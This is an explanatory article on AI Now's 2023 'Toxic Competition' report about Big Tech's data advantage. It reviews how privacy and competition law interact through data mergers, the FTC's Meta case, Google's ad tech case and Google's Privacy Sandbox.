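# "Toxic Competition": AI Now's 2023 report on Big Tech's data advantage

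## What the report is and the idea of toxic competition behind it

*Toxic Competition: Regulating Big Tech's Data Advantage* is an AI Now Institute policy report on the power that large technology companies gain from what they know about people. The institute published it on April 11, 2023, as a chapter of about ten pages in that year's Landscape report, and also posted it separately. Its central claim is that these companies exploit the gap between privacy law and competition law, and that regulators should therefore enforce the two together. Its two case studies are mergers and online advertising.

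The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, studies the effects of artificial intelligence on society. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West wrote its 2023 Landscape report, *Confronting Tech Power*, with research and editorial help from four others. In 2021, several members of the institute had joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to advise the office of its chair, Lina Khan, on AI. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, and because the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, it also does much of the work that privacy regulators do in other countries. Kak and Myers West recall in the report that ChatGPT came out during the group's last month at the FTC. They wrote as advocates who had recently left government, and the chapter sets out an agenda for enforcement without presenting new data.

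### Its place in the Landscape report

The premise of the Landscape report is that "There is no AI without Big Tech". Kak and Myers West use "Big Tech" to mean Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, and they credit these companies with three advantages. The first is data, because whoever holds the widest and deepest records of people's behavior will have an edge in making consumer AI products. The second is computing power. Only a handful of companies own the data centers that AI needs, and startups ("barnacles on the hull of Big Tech") have to rent from them. The third is geopolitical. Washington has come to see AI companies as strategic assets in a race with China, which gives politicians a reason to support them and not restrain them.

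These claims date from the spring of 2023. Kak and Myers West cite the companies' acquisitions as evidence of the data advantage and do not compare any AI products. The chapter on toxic competition hardly mentions AI. Whether the advantage holds in AI is an empirical question, separate from whether it holds in advertising.

The Landscape report also has four strategic priorities. The first is to make companies show that they are not doing harm, so that the public doesn't have to look for the damage afterwards. The second is for policymakers to stop handling privacy, competition and other areas of technology policy separately. The third is for advocates to notice when industry adopts a reform in order to weaken it. One example is a facial recognition law in Washington state that Microsoft supported, which required audits where many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. The fourth is for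 advocates to organize workers and shareholders as well as press for legislation. The chapter's call to join privacy and competition enforcement fits the second priority, and its other main demand, for merger reviews that try to predict abuse, follows from the first.

Other chapters make arguments that these ten pages leave out. One covers data minimization, which means rules limiting what data a company may collect, how it may use them and how long it may keep them. Kak and Myers West count such rules as AI policy because they would shrink the data advantage and make some systems impossible to build. In the antitrust chapter, they ask Congress to pass a package of bills from 2021 and 2022, and they want some mergers to be invalid from the outset unless the companies can justify them. In the chapter on large-scale AI models, they oppose exempting general-purpose AI from the European Union's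 AI Act, which was then still a draft. They also argue that developers should be responsible for harms that stem from their own choices of data and design, even when another company uses the model.

### Two bodies of law, two kinds of data

Privacy law governs what information organizations may collect about people, on what grounds, and with whom they may share it. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, protects rivalry between companies. It forbids cartels, lets authorities block mergers that would substantially lessen competition, and bars dominant companies from abusing their position.

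Traditionally, competition lawyers saw little conflict between competition and privacy. *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface* (2021), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, says that antitrust theory treats privacy as a feature, like quality, that improves with competition. The essay objects that privacy has also grown into a separate body of law over 25 years, and that this law can clash with antitrust at the margins. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority and its Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, have accepted that the two can clash, and undertook in a joint statement to look for common ground and anticipate tensions (CMA and ICO, 2021).

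Much of the tension depends on who collects the data. First-party data are collected by a company about people on services it runs, and third-party data are collected by a company about people on sites or apps that belong to someone else. Companies usually collect third-party data with third-party cookies, small files that an outside company places in a visitor's browser so that it can recognize the same browser on other sites. For example, a newspaper that records which articles a subscriber opens has first-party data, while an advertising company with trackers on the newspaper's pages, a shoe shop's site and a health forum has third-party data from all three.

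Google has plenty of both first-party and third-party data. The CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020), the final report of a year-long market study, counted more than 50 Google services aimed at users and cited studies that found Google's tags on over 80% of the most popular websites. Facebook's tags were on 40–50%. So a law that restricts only third-party data takes some data away from Google, but Google keeps what it collects through Search, Gmail and YouTube, while a small advertising company may have nothing left. Kak and Myers West, following the American law professor Maurice Stucke, call this a loophole. Their main example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace third-party cookies in the Chrome browser.

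The standard remedy for such an imbalance in competition law is to order the dominant company to give rivals access to its data. Kak and Myers West reject this remedy for advertising because it would put the same personal records in more hands, and they expect a race to the bottom. They would rather have bright-line rules against collecting the data in the first place, meaning flat prohibitions that leave little to case-by-case judgment. The CMA, whose market study they cite with approval, was more willing to require sharing. It wanted a new regulator with the power to make Google open up data to rival search engines. The disagreement is limited, however, because the CMA's concern in search was with records of queries and clicks, which help a search engine improve its results, while Kak and Myers West were writing about data for targeting ads.

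### How competition turns toxic

The idea in the chapter's title comes from Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi, a professor of competition law at Oxford, who together wrote the 2020 book *Competition Overdose*. (Stucke also gave feedback on the Landscape report.) It applies mainly to behavioral advertising, which chooses ads for a person based on records of what they have done. The older alternative, contextual advertising, matches ads to the page, such as an ad for running shoes beside an article on marathons, regardless of who is reading.

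In an ordinary market, the person who uses the product also pays for it, so a bakery that wants its rival's customers has to bake better or cheaper bread. An ad-funded site is paid by advertisers instead, and it earns more from behavioral advertising than from contextual advertising. It can therefore pull ahead by learning more about its users and holding their attention longer, whether or not they like it. Stucke, whom the chapter quotes, describes this competition as "about us, not for us". Competition is toxic in this sense when companies win by exploiting users more effectively, so adding rivals leaves users worse off. Stucke's own example, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, is the contest between TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, where another TikTok would be one more company after the same attention and data.

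Users rarely leave the companies with the worst privacy practices, and the CMA found reasons why. The average visit to Google's privacy page lasted 47 seconds in one 28-day period, and 85% of visits lasted less than ten seconds. Facebook users could not turn off personalized advertising without giving up the service. A company that collected less data would struggle to win customers by doing so, since few people would find out.

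The cost of restraint, however, is immediate. Stucke cites a CMA figure that a publisher earns about 70% less if it gives up behavioral advertising while its competitors keep it. If several news sites each earned 100 from behavioral advertising, a site that gave it up alone would earn about 30.

| The site | Its competitors | The site's advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|
| tracks users | track users | 100 |
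| stops | track users | 30 |
| stops | stop | unknown |
| tracks users | stop | unknown |

If one site alone stops tracking, its advertising revenue falls from 100 to 30, so none stops. A new site faces the same choice, so it tracks too, and its readers have one more company following them. This can happen without malice, because even an editor who dislikes tracking would hesitate to give up 70% of the site's advertising revenue.

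If a law forbids all sites to track users, advertisers can no longer get profiles from a competing site, so a site no longer loses them by being the only one to stop tracking. This is why Stucke favors legal guardrails and expects little from additional rivals. He thinks competition will often favor privacy again once the law rules out the profitable abuse.

In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, the players end up worse off than if they had all held back, but in this example the sites may be content at 100 each, and the harm falls on their readers. So even if every publisher understood this, publishers as a group might not ask for the law.

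### What the 70% figure measures

The number comes from an experiment Google ran in summer 2019. Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the Black Box*, explain how they and other CMA staff used it. Google randomly assigned ad impressions (single showings of an ad) to two groups. One ran as usual, while in the other Google's systems could not read the information attached to the visitor's cookie. The CMA obtained the British part of the data, a few million impressions, and corrected for several problems in how the sample was formed. Its best estimate was that the missing cookie information cut average publisher revenue by around 70%. The loss was larger for visitors with older cookies, whose profiles were probably fuller, and smaller for people on browsers that already resisted tracking, such as Safari and Firefox. In its interim report, the CMA had estimated 50–65%, as IAB UK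 (2020), the trade body for digital advertising, noted in its response.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the cookie information caused the difference. But it is weaker evidence of what a publisher would lose by giving up behavioral advertising. Google hid the information on scattered impressions, and no publisher had prepared by finding advertisers who wanted contextual space. A site that switched deliberately might lose less. The figure also covers only display advertising, so a newspaper with subscribers would lose a smaller share of its total income.

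The largest gap is the third row of the table. Thornton and colleagues say the experiment cannot show what would happen if third-party cookies disappeared everywhere. They expected a milder effect, because advertisers would turn to contextual targeting or other ways of tracking people across sites, such as fingerprinting, which recognizes a device by its technical traits. Later tests with Google's replacements for cookies switched on showed a smaller loss of around 30%, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*.

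The gap weakens the industry's case as much as it limits Stucke's. IAB UK used the interim estimate to warn that a requirement to offer content without targeted advertising would significantly affect how media owners fund themselves. That requirement would apply to everyone, but the estimate comes from a market in which almost everyone else was still tracking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much sites would earn after a general ban. Publishers would lose little if they still earned 90, but they would have a serious complaint if they earned 40.

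Some of this competition probably benefits consumers a little, as suggested by research IAB UK cited in which most consumers preferred relevant ads to irrelevant ones. But preferring relevant ads, given that there will be ads, is not consent to the tracking behind them. Stucke points out that when Apple began asking iPhone users directly whether apps could track them, most chose privacy.

### What is left for competition law

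If the cure is a rule that binds everyone, it is unclear why competition law is needed. Stucke himself writes that policymakers cannot rely on antitrust to correct this failure. Kak and Myers West want both such a rule and competition law enforcement. They warn that competition can be toxic, but they also write that Big Tech gets away with privacy harms because it faces so little competition. The two claims are compatible. A dominant company can take more data than people would like because they have nowhere else to go, while a small company takes it because abstaining would put it at a disadvantage. These problems need different remedies, and more rivals would help only with the first.

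Some legal scholars doubt that competition law belongs in the partnership. Bamberger and Corren (2026), in *Untangling Privacy and Competition*, argue that it operates as an "anti-privacy framework" because its analysis systematically puts corporate interests ahead of consumer protection. Ormerod, in an essay in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, accepts that competitive pressure can induce companies to exploit data and that privacy rules tend to benefit the largest companies. Ormerod would have policymakers rely mostly on direct rules about data and use competition policy for one essential purpose, to rein in companies that have grown too big for such rules to work on them.

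## Mergers that bring data, from DoubleClick in 2007 to 2026

Merger review lets competition authorities limit in advance the data a company can gain by buying another. Bamberger and Corren, otherwise skeptical of competition law, count merger review among the few areas where the aims of competition law and privacy law align. Blocking a purchase keeps a rival independent and keeps two sets of personal records separate.

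Kak and Myers West list ten data mergers, acquisitions whose value lies largely in the data they bring or the means of collecting it. The list runs from Google's purchase of DoubleClick in 2007 to Amazon's bid for the robot vacuum maker iRobot in 2022. By their count, eight of the ten went through. They picked these deals as examples, so the list can't show how often Big Tech buys companies for their data.

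### DoubleClick and the price of a free product

DoubleClick sold software that websites used to manage their advertising space, and ran an exchange where advertisers bid for it. Google agreed to buy the company for $3.1 billion after its own software for publishers had failed to catch on. At the time, Google pointed out that its privacy policies barred it from combining its own records with those from other websites. The data became important in 2016, when Google dropped that restriction. It could then gather what it knew about a person under a single identifier and target ads more precisely. It also masked these identifiers, which made it harder for publishers to track their own readers.

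Kak and Myers West note that by 2016 Google had more market power and less reason to fear that users would leave. That may be why it made the change, but the timing doesn't prove it, and Google said it was adjusting to people who use several devices. Either way, Google was free to change the restriction because it was only a company policy, which no authority had made a condition of the merger.

In 2007, Peter Swire, an American privacy scholar, offered the FTC a way to account for such risks. Regulators reviewing a merger consider whether it will leave customers worse off, usually through higher prices. A free service can get worse while its price stays at zero, and Swire argued that lost privacy is a loss of quality. Suppose two free email services compete and only one scans messages for advertising. If that service buys the other and scans its mail too, users still pay nothing, but those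 who preferred unscanned email lose that option. Because the FTC already considered quality, it would have needed no new law to consider this loss.

The FTC cleared the deal in December 2007. Kak and Myers West write that the commission chose not to take up Swire's points. That is a little unfair, because the commission wrote in its closing statement that it had examined whether the deal might harm privacy as a non-price feature of competition, and had found no basis for a challenge. Swire's argument works best when the merging companies compete for the same users on privacy. Google and DoubleClick hardly did, since few of the people DoubleClick tracked had heard of it.

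### What Facebook learned from Onavo

Facebook bought Onavo in 2013 for $120 million. Onavo made a virtual private network (VPN), an app that sends a phone's internet traffic through its maker's servers, so the maker can see which other apps people use and how often. Facebook used this traffic to track its competitors' reach, according to internal documents that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018. Facebook later paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install a rebranded version, until Apple blocked the app for breaking its rules.

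According to Kak and Myers West, the Onavo data played a significant role in Facebook's decision to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Facebook needed to know which apps were growing, in more detail than their makers published. Unlike advertising, this did not require knowing what any particular person did, so removing every name from the records would have protected the users and left Facebook's advantage intact.

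The European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp after Facebook said it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start linking users' phone numbers to Facebook accounts. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information. The approval stood, and the fine was less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp.

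### Giphy, Fitbit and One Medical

Reviewers have since looked more closely at data, though it has seldom been the main ground for a decision. Giphy runs a library of short animated images that people insert into messages on many apps. Britain's CMA rejected Meta's purchase of Giphy in 2021, partly because Meta could have required TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat to hand over more data about British users in return for access. The CMA also feared that Meta would cut competitors off from Giphy and that Giphy would never become a rival in advertising, so it would probably have rejected the deal even without the concern about data. Meta had paid $315 million for Giphy and sold it in 2023 for $53 million.

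Data was much more central to Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. The European Commission approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Google not use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years. Unlike Google's policy on DoubleClick, this condition is legally binding, but it leaves Google free to use the data for other purposes.

In February 2023 the FTC decided not to block Amazon's $3.9 billion purchase of One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, joined by Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, warned in a separate statement that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, exempts "de-identified" records, which lack names and other identifying details. Amazon could use such records for its own benefit, because the law does not limit their use to the purpose for which a clinic collected them. Merger law could not easily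 address this gap, because an online shop and a chain of clinics hardly compete. The FTC would have struggled to show a loss of competition, however sensitive the records were.

In *Big Tech Acquisitions*, Affeldt and Kesler (2021) followed more than 50 apps in Google's Play Store that the five Big Tech companies bought between 2015 and 2019. About half disappeared. The survivors tended to become free and to ask for more privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts. Swire worried about this trade, although some users may have been happy to stop paying. The evidence is modest because only about 25 apps survived, and other apps may have become more intrusive over the same years. Permissions also show only what data an app may read, not whether the buyer adds that data to its other records.

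### Intervening before the harm

Kak and Myers West want authorities to step in earlier, which American law already allows in principle. The Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, so the government can act on a probable harm before it happens. Lawyers call this the incipiency standard. In practice, the government has to predict a merger's effect, and that prediction is hard to prove for a young company with many users and little revenue.

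In April 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department were rewriting their merger guidelines, which explain how they decide which deals to challenge. The guidelines don't bind judges, but judges often consult them. In the new version, published in December 2023, the agencies state that a platform that buys data useful for matching or prediction may weaken rival platforms by denying them that data. This addresses harm to competitors more than harm to the people the data describe.

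After the change of administration, the new FTC chair kept the guidelines in force through a February 2025 memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025). He justified the decision publicly in the FTC announcement by saying that rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive and that constantly changing them undermines the agency's credibility. The Department of Justice took a similar position and pointed out that the first guidelines, from 1968, had lasted through four administrations.

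The same guidelines can be enforced quite differently, however. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), a law firm article, describes them as part of a wider policy under President Biden that made reviews harder and costlier and may have deterred some deals. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) reports that under President Trump the agencies had settled at least 12 merger investigations by July 2026, several of them in the usual way, by having the companies sell part of the business. This remedy works less well for data than for physical assets such as gas stations, because a company can keep a copy of the data it sells.

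A bill in Congress, the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, would have gone further. The government normally has to show that a merger is likely to do harm, but the bill would have required a dominant platform buying an actual or potential competitor to show that the deal was harmless. Under the bill, access to additional data could by itself count as strengthening a platform's position, and so could have been a ground for stopping a purchase. A House committee approved the bill in 2021, but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended in January 2023. Kak and Myers West still described it as pending three months later.

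Whether such a presumption is wise depends on whether blocking a harmless purchase does more harm than allowing a damaging one. The presumption would stop some harmless purchases, and investors might put less money into startups if they could not hope to sell them to a large company. But when a large company buys a startup that would have grown into a serious rival, the loss is large and authorities can rarely undo it.

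The European Commission's jurisdiction over mergers depends on the companies' revenue, and a startup with millions of users may earn too little for its sale to be reviewed. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging national authorities to refer smaller deals to it, even those below their own thresholds. The test case was the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national authorities cannot refer a deal that they have no power to review themselves.

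The ruling had nothing to do with data, but it closed much of the referral route that Kak and Myers West had welcomed. Some countries, including Italy and Denmark, have given their authorities the power to call in small deals, and these authorities can still refer them to the Commission. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms to tell the Commission when they plan to buy a digital service or a company that enables data collection, though it gives the Commission no new power to block the purchase.

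The Commission is revising its merger guidelines and aims to finish by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May interpret the draft as making efficiencies, the benefits companies expect from merging, central. This may make data mergers easier to defend, because combining data often improves a product.

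### iRobot and the cost of stopping a deal

Amazon agreed in 2022 to pay $1.7 billion for iRobot, whose Roomba vacuums map the homes they clean. When the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023, its concerns included the advantage Amazon might gain from iRobot's user data. Its formal objections that November focused instead on the risk that Amazon would make it harder for rival vacuum makers to sell on its marketplace. Amazon abandoned the deal in January 2024, before any final decision, and iRobot cut about a third of its staff. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy under a plan that transferred ownership to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that builds its vacuums.

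Critics of merger enforcement, including iRobot's co-founder Colin Angle, blame regulators for the company's bankruptcy. They have a point, because Amazon could have absorbed iRobot's losses and would probably have kept it going. But iRobot was already in decline. Its revenue fell from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to $1.18 billion in 2022, before the in-depth investigation began, as cheaper Chinese vacuums took its customers. The law also lets merging companies argue that the target would otherwise fail and has no less harmful buyer. The bankruptcy shows that stopping a merger can do harm, but not that the Commission was wrong about Amazon's marketplace. The gain for privacy was limited because, although Amazon did not get the maps, merger law did not restrict what iRobot or its next owner could do with them.

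### The case against Meta

The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 it sued Facebook, claiming that the company had bought them to protect a monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025 (*Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

The outcome depended on which apps compete with one another. The FTC defined a market for sharing with friends that included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the small network MeWe. Meta wanted to include TikTok and YouTube, which would bring its market share below monopoly level. The judge agreed with Meta. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They mostly watch videos, many of them short, TikTok-style clips from strangers.

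The FTC had sued under a statute that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the judge required proof that Meta has a monopoly now. It was not enough that Meta might have had one when it bought Instagram.

Data was incidental to the ruling. The court did not decide whether the purchases were anticompetitive, and it left WhatsApp out of its analysis because both sides agreed that it was not in the relevant market. But the FTC did make an argument like Swire's, claiming that Meta had raised its "quality-adjusted price" by showing more ads, letting users' opinion of the apps decline and neglecting features for friends. The judge found that people mind ads only slightly. In one experiment, users who saw no ads spent 7% more time on Facebook, and fewer than 0.01% of users took up an ad-free version in Europe that costs from €5.99 a month. These figures measure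 dislike of ads, not of tracking, which users barely see. Still, they suggest that Swire's argument is hard to win in court, where someone has to show how much users lost.

The FTC appealed in January 2026. According to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the FTC argued in its May brief that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit began, and more than two dozen state attorneys general then backed the appeal. On August 27, the Washington Legal Foundation asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026).

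Kak and Myers West could fairly cite the case as a reason to intervene early, since 13 years passed between the Instagram purchase and the verdict. Their opponents could reply that TikTok, which reached the United States only in 2018, did what the FTC thought no newcomer could do, though this will do little to reassure anyone who accepts the idea of toxic competition.

### The case against Google's advertising tools

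In 2023, the Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its advertising technology, including software it had bought with DoubleClick. On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for the software publishers use to manage ad space and for the exchanges that auction it. She rejected a third claim, about tools for advertisers.

The Department of Justice had alleged that Google subverted competition through acquisitions and manipulated auctions. Brinkema accepted that buying DoubleClick had helped Google gain its power but did not find the purchase itself anticompetitive. She found that Google broke the law afterwards, by tying its exchange to its publisher software and writing auction rules that favored itself. Data was again incidental to the case, which Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* describes as being about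 "technical integrations and exclusionary design".

The government wanted Google to sell the exchange. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected that and every other structural remedy, as PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reported. She thought a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google must instead connect its products to Prebid, an open-source system for auctioning ads, and let its exchange bid through competitors' publisher software. The Department of Justice (2026) also lists data-sharing requirements and a ban on bidding practices that favor Google's own products. Hale's *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* (2026) noted that a monitor will oversee compliance. The department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial'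 Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Kak and Myers West distrust data-sharing remedies in advertising, but whether their objection applies here depends on which data Google has to share. Records of bids and prices would help publishers compare exchanges without exposing any reader. But an exchange needs some information about the person viewing the page to bid for a targeted ad, so more of that information may be shared if Google's exchange takes part in more auctions. More competition in these auctions will probably earn publishers more money, but it gives them no reason to track their readers less.

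## Privacy measures that favor large firms, 2018 to 2026

The second main argument of the chapter on toxic competition is that a privacy rule can reduce some tracking while weakening Google's competitors. The remedy in the advertising case, by contrast, may help those competitors without reducing tracking.

"Toxic Competition" starts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, and later laws such as California's. Kak and Myers West think most of these laws and proposals concentrate on third-party cookies. Such rules don't restrict the data Google collects on its own services, so they also shift advertisers' money to Google. A stroller maker that wants to reach new parents, for example, will move its spending to Google from news sites, which can no longer tell which readers are new parents. Google's competitors shrink,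 and Google keeps collecting data.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to process first-party data as well as third-party data. But a person who uses Gmail every day will probably agree to Google's terms more readily than to those of an advertising company they have never heard of. If the GDPR favors large companies, it does so mostly through how companies comply with it and how authorities enforce it.

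### Google's plan to replace cookies

Google launched the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019 and said in January 2020 that Chrome would drop third-party cookies within two years. Chrome itself would do some of the ad targeting. One early tool, FLoC, sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits. Google abandoned it after digital rights campaigners warned of discrimination and predatory targeting (Fortune, 2024). Its replacement, Topics, let Chrome tell advertisers about a user's interests. Another tool, Protected Audience, ran ad auctions on the user's own device, so that a shoe shop could advertise to past visitors without a third-party cookie.

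Publishers objected that Google was redesigning Chrome while competing with them to sell advertising. The CMA received complaints in autumn 2020, including one from the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, and opened an investigation in January 2021. It was mainly concerned that other companies would no longer be able to track users while Google still could. It also feared that Google would favor its own advertising business and give Chrome users too little choice about how it used their data.

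In a 2003 report on Microsoft, security experts warned that the company might present new restrictions on customers as the cure for flaws its monopoly had helped cause. Kak and Myers West see this as a precedent and think Google was doing the same with privacy.

### What Google promised

In February 2022, Google made legally binding commitments and the CMA closed the investigation. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) made no finding on whether Google had broken the law. Google agreed to consult other companies, to test its tools with the CMA's involvement, and to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies so that the CMA could raise any remaining objections.

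Kak and Myers West considered the "data silos" the strongest of these promises. In the CMA's *Google Commitments Offer* (2022), Google promised that once the cookies were gone, it would not use people's Chrome history, or data from websites that use Google Analytics, to target ads anywhere. It would also stop using its first-party data to target ads on other companies' sites. This second promise did not cover Google's own sites, so Google could still use a person's searches to choose the ads they saw on YouTube. An industry association had complained that an earlier draft seemed to give "carte blanche" for first-party data. The CMA acknowledged that such data raise privacy issues too, but thought the commitments needed little or no change on this point.

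By January 2024 the CMA was less comfortable. It wrote in a progress report that advertisers might move their spending to "walled gardens" owned by companies with plenty of first-party data, such as Google, Meta and Amazon (CMA, 2024). It said it would consider further limits on how Google used first-party data on its own sites. Kak and Myers West had described the same shift nine months earlier.

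"Toxic Competition" also doubted that anyone could police the silos. It described an internal monitoring committee at Google and objected that the regulator would carry the burden of preventing harm. The actual arrangement was stronger, because Google had to pay for a monitoring trustee, subject to the CMA's approval, who would review logs of access to the relevant data and report every quarter. Almost two years later, the CMA still had unanswered questions about Google's internal data controls, although it judged that Google was complying. An outside monitor can check a log but has to rely on Google's engineers to explain which systems produce it and what those systems leave out.

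### Google's retreat

The silos never took effect, because Google's promises about data applied only after Chrome ended support for third-party cookies. Google postponed that step several times. In July 2024 it said it would keep the cookies and ask users whether to restrict them, and in April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask. On October 17, 2025, Google announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) that it would retire most of the tools, including Topics and Protected Audience, because of low adoption. Fewer than 20% of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions.

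The CMA (2025) released Google from the commitments the same day, less than four years into a six-year term. All 15 organizations that responded to its consultation had opposed the release, many because Google could change its mind again. The CMA replied that its concerns had rested on Google's plan to remove the cookies, that this plan no longer existed, and that it could open a new investigation if necessary. Movement for an Open Web called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

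Kak and Myers West had predicted that replacing third-party cookies would entrench Google. Chrome kept the cookies, so the prediction was never tested. The episode counts somewhat against their broader claim that Big Tech companies no longer need third-party tracking. If removing the cookies would have hurt only Google's competitors, it is hard to see why Google abandoned the plan. The CMA's supervision may have removed much of the benefit. A respondent told the CMA that Google still had a commercial reason to remove the cookies, and some feared that it would do so once the supervision ended.

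The outcome was better for competition than for privacy. Publishers and advertising companies can still compete with Google for targeted ads, but they do it by tracking Chrome users as before. The CMA had taken privacy into account by consulting the Information Commissioner's Office and accepting that publishers might lose some revenue if tracking was reduced. But its power to intervene came from competition law, so it had no grounds to insist on the plan's privacy measures once Google dropped the plan.

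### Evidence from the GDPR and from Apple

Two other changes did go ahead, and researchers have measured their effects. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. These vendors supply advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many receive data about the sites' visitors.

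One week after the law took effect, the average site used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares and so gives the largest vendors the most weight. Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data, and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

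These results support the claim that a privacy law can help the largest companies. They also show a privacy gain, since each site shared data with fewer outsiders. Overall, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the law's effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The study measures how many sites used each vendor, which is only a rough guide to revenue. It also doesn't directly test the move from third-party to first-party data, because Google and Facebook were third parties on these sites. They gained share in third-party tracking, perhaps because websites thought a well-known vendor was a smaller legal risk.

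Apple's tracking prompt is closer to the case that Kak and Myers West had in mind. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Konrad Kollnig, Anastasia Shuba and colleagues, compared versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store from before and after the change. Apple blocked access to its advertising identifier, a code that let companies recognize the same phone in different apps. But the apps contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code that collects data for outside companies) as before, and some used fingerprinting to get around the rule. Apple's definition of tracking did not cover what a company does with data from its own apps.

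Kollnig and colleagues concluded that Apple's change strengthened companies with large stores of first-party data. The inference is reasonable, though they examined the apps' code and data traffic, not sales. But Meta, which has more first-party data than almost any other company, estimated in February 2022 that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. It had relied on data from other companies' apps to learn which ads led to a purchase. So a rule against third-party tracking can hurt one Big Tech company while helping another, and the company that controls the phone or the browser is best placed to benefit. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the purpose of the prompt but found that Apple had made the process needlessly burdensome for other companies' apps and that small publishers suffered most.

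### Sharing the data or limiting its collection

A dispute over LinkedIn illustrates why Kak and Myers West oppose making Google share its data with competitors. The company hiQ copied information from LinkedIn profiles and used it in software that analyzed employers' workforces. LinkedIn cut off hiQ's access and said it was protecting users' privacy, while hiQ said LinkedIn wanted to eliminate a competitor. A federal appeals court ordered LinkedIn to keep the profiles open to hiQ while the case continued. Erika Douglas's *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface* points out that the order let hiQ go on overriding users' privacy settings in the name of competition, although the FTC had punished other platforms for ignoring such settings. In 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled.

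Letting users move their own data is a milder form of sharing, because each person decides whether to do it. Douglas warns that it could also backfire if people move their data from new services to the large platforms their friends already use.

The GDPR's principle of data minimization is a forerunner of the limits on collection that Kak and Myers West prefer. It lets a company collect only the data necessary for a stated purpose. They say the principle has had little effect, because authorities are overworked and "necessary" is open to interpretation. A company whose purpose is to earn as much as possible from ads can argue that it needs almost everything. They mention a rare success in Sweden, where the privacy authority stopped a school from using facial recognition to take attendance because it was disproportionate to the task.

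The newer proposals would ban specific practices, such as using personal data to target ads or, for employers, collecting biometric data (measurements of the body, such as face scans). To enforce the ad ban, a regulator would only have to show that a company used browsing records to choose an ad, without arguing about whether the company needed them. But a flat ban would also stop uses that people might like, such as a bookshop advertising a new novel to readers of the author's last one. Companies will also dispute what the ban covers, for instance whether a recommended video that a sponsor has paid for counts as an ad.

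### Critics of the route

Bamberger and Corren also want direct limits on the collection and use of personal data, but they think competition law mostly hinders such limits. They argue that regulators confuse the market in which people choose among services, and might pick the most private, with the market in which companies sell advertisers and others the ability to predict and influence people's behavior. Competition authorities usually protect the second market because it is large and profitable, and making it more competitive means sharing the data with more companies. Bamberger and Corren also object that regulators treat privacy as little more than consent and choice, when it should mean freedom from surveillance.

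The Privacy Sandbox fits this account quite well. The CMA described third-party cookies as a fundamental building block for the companies that compete with Google, and its intervention helped those companies keep them. Kak and Myers West could answer that the CMA applied competition law in isolation, the practice they want to end. But they would have to explain how a competition authority could have demanded less tracking from companies that were not dominant, since the law on abuse of dominance doesn't apply to them.

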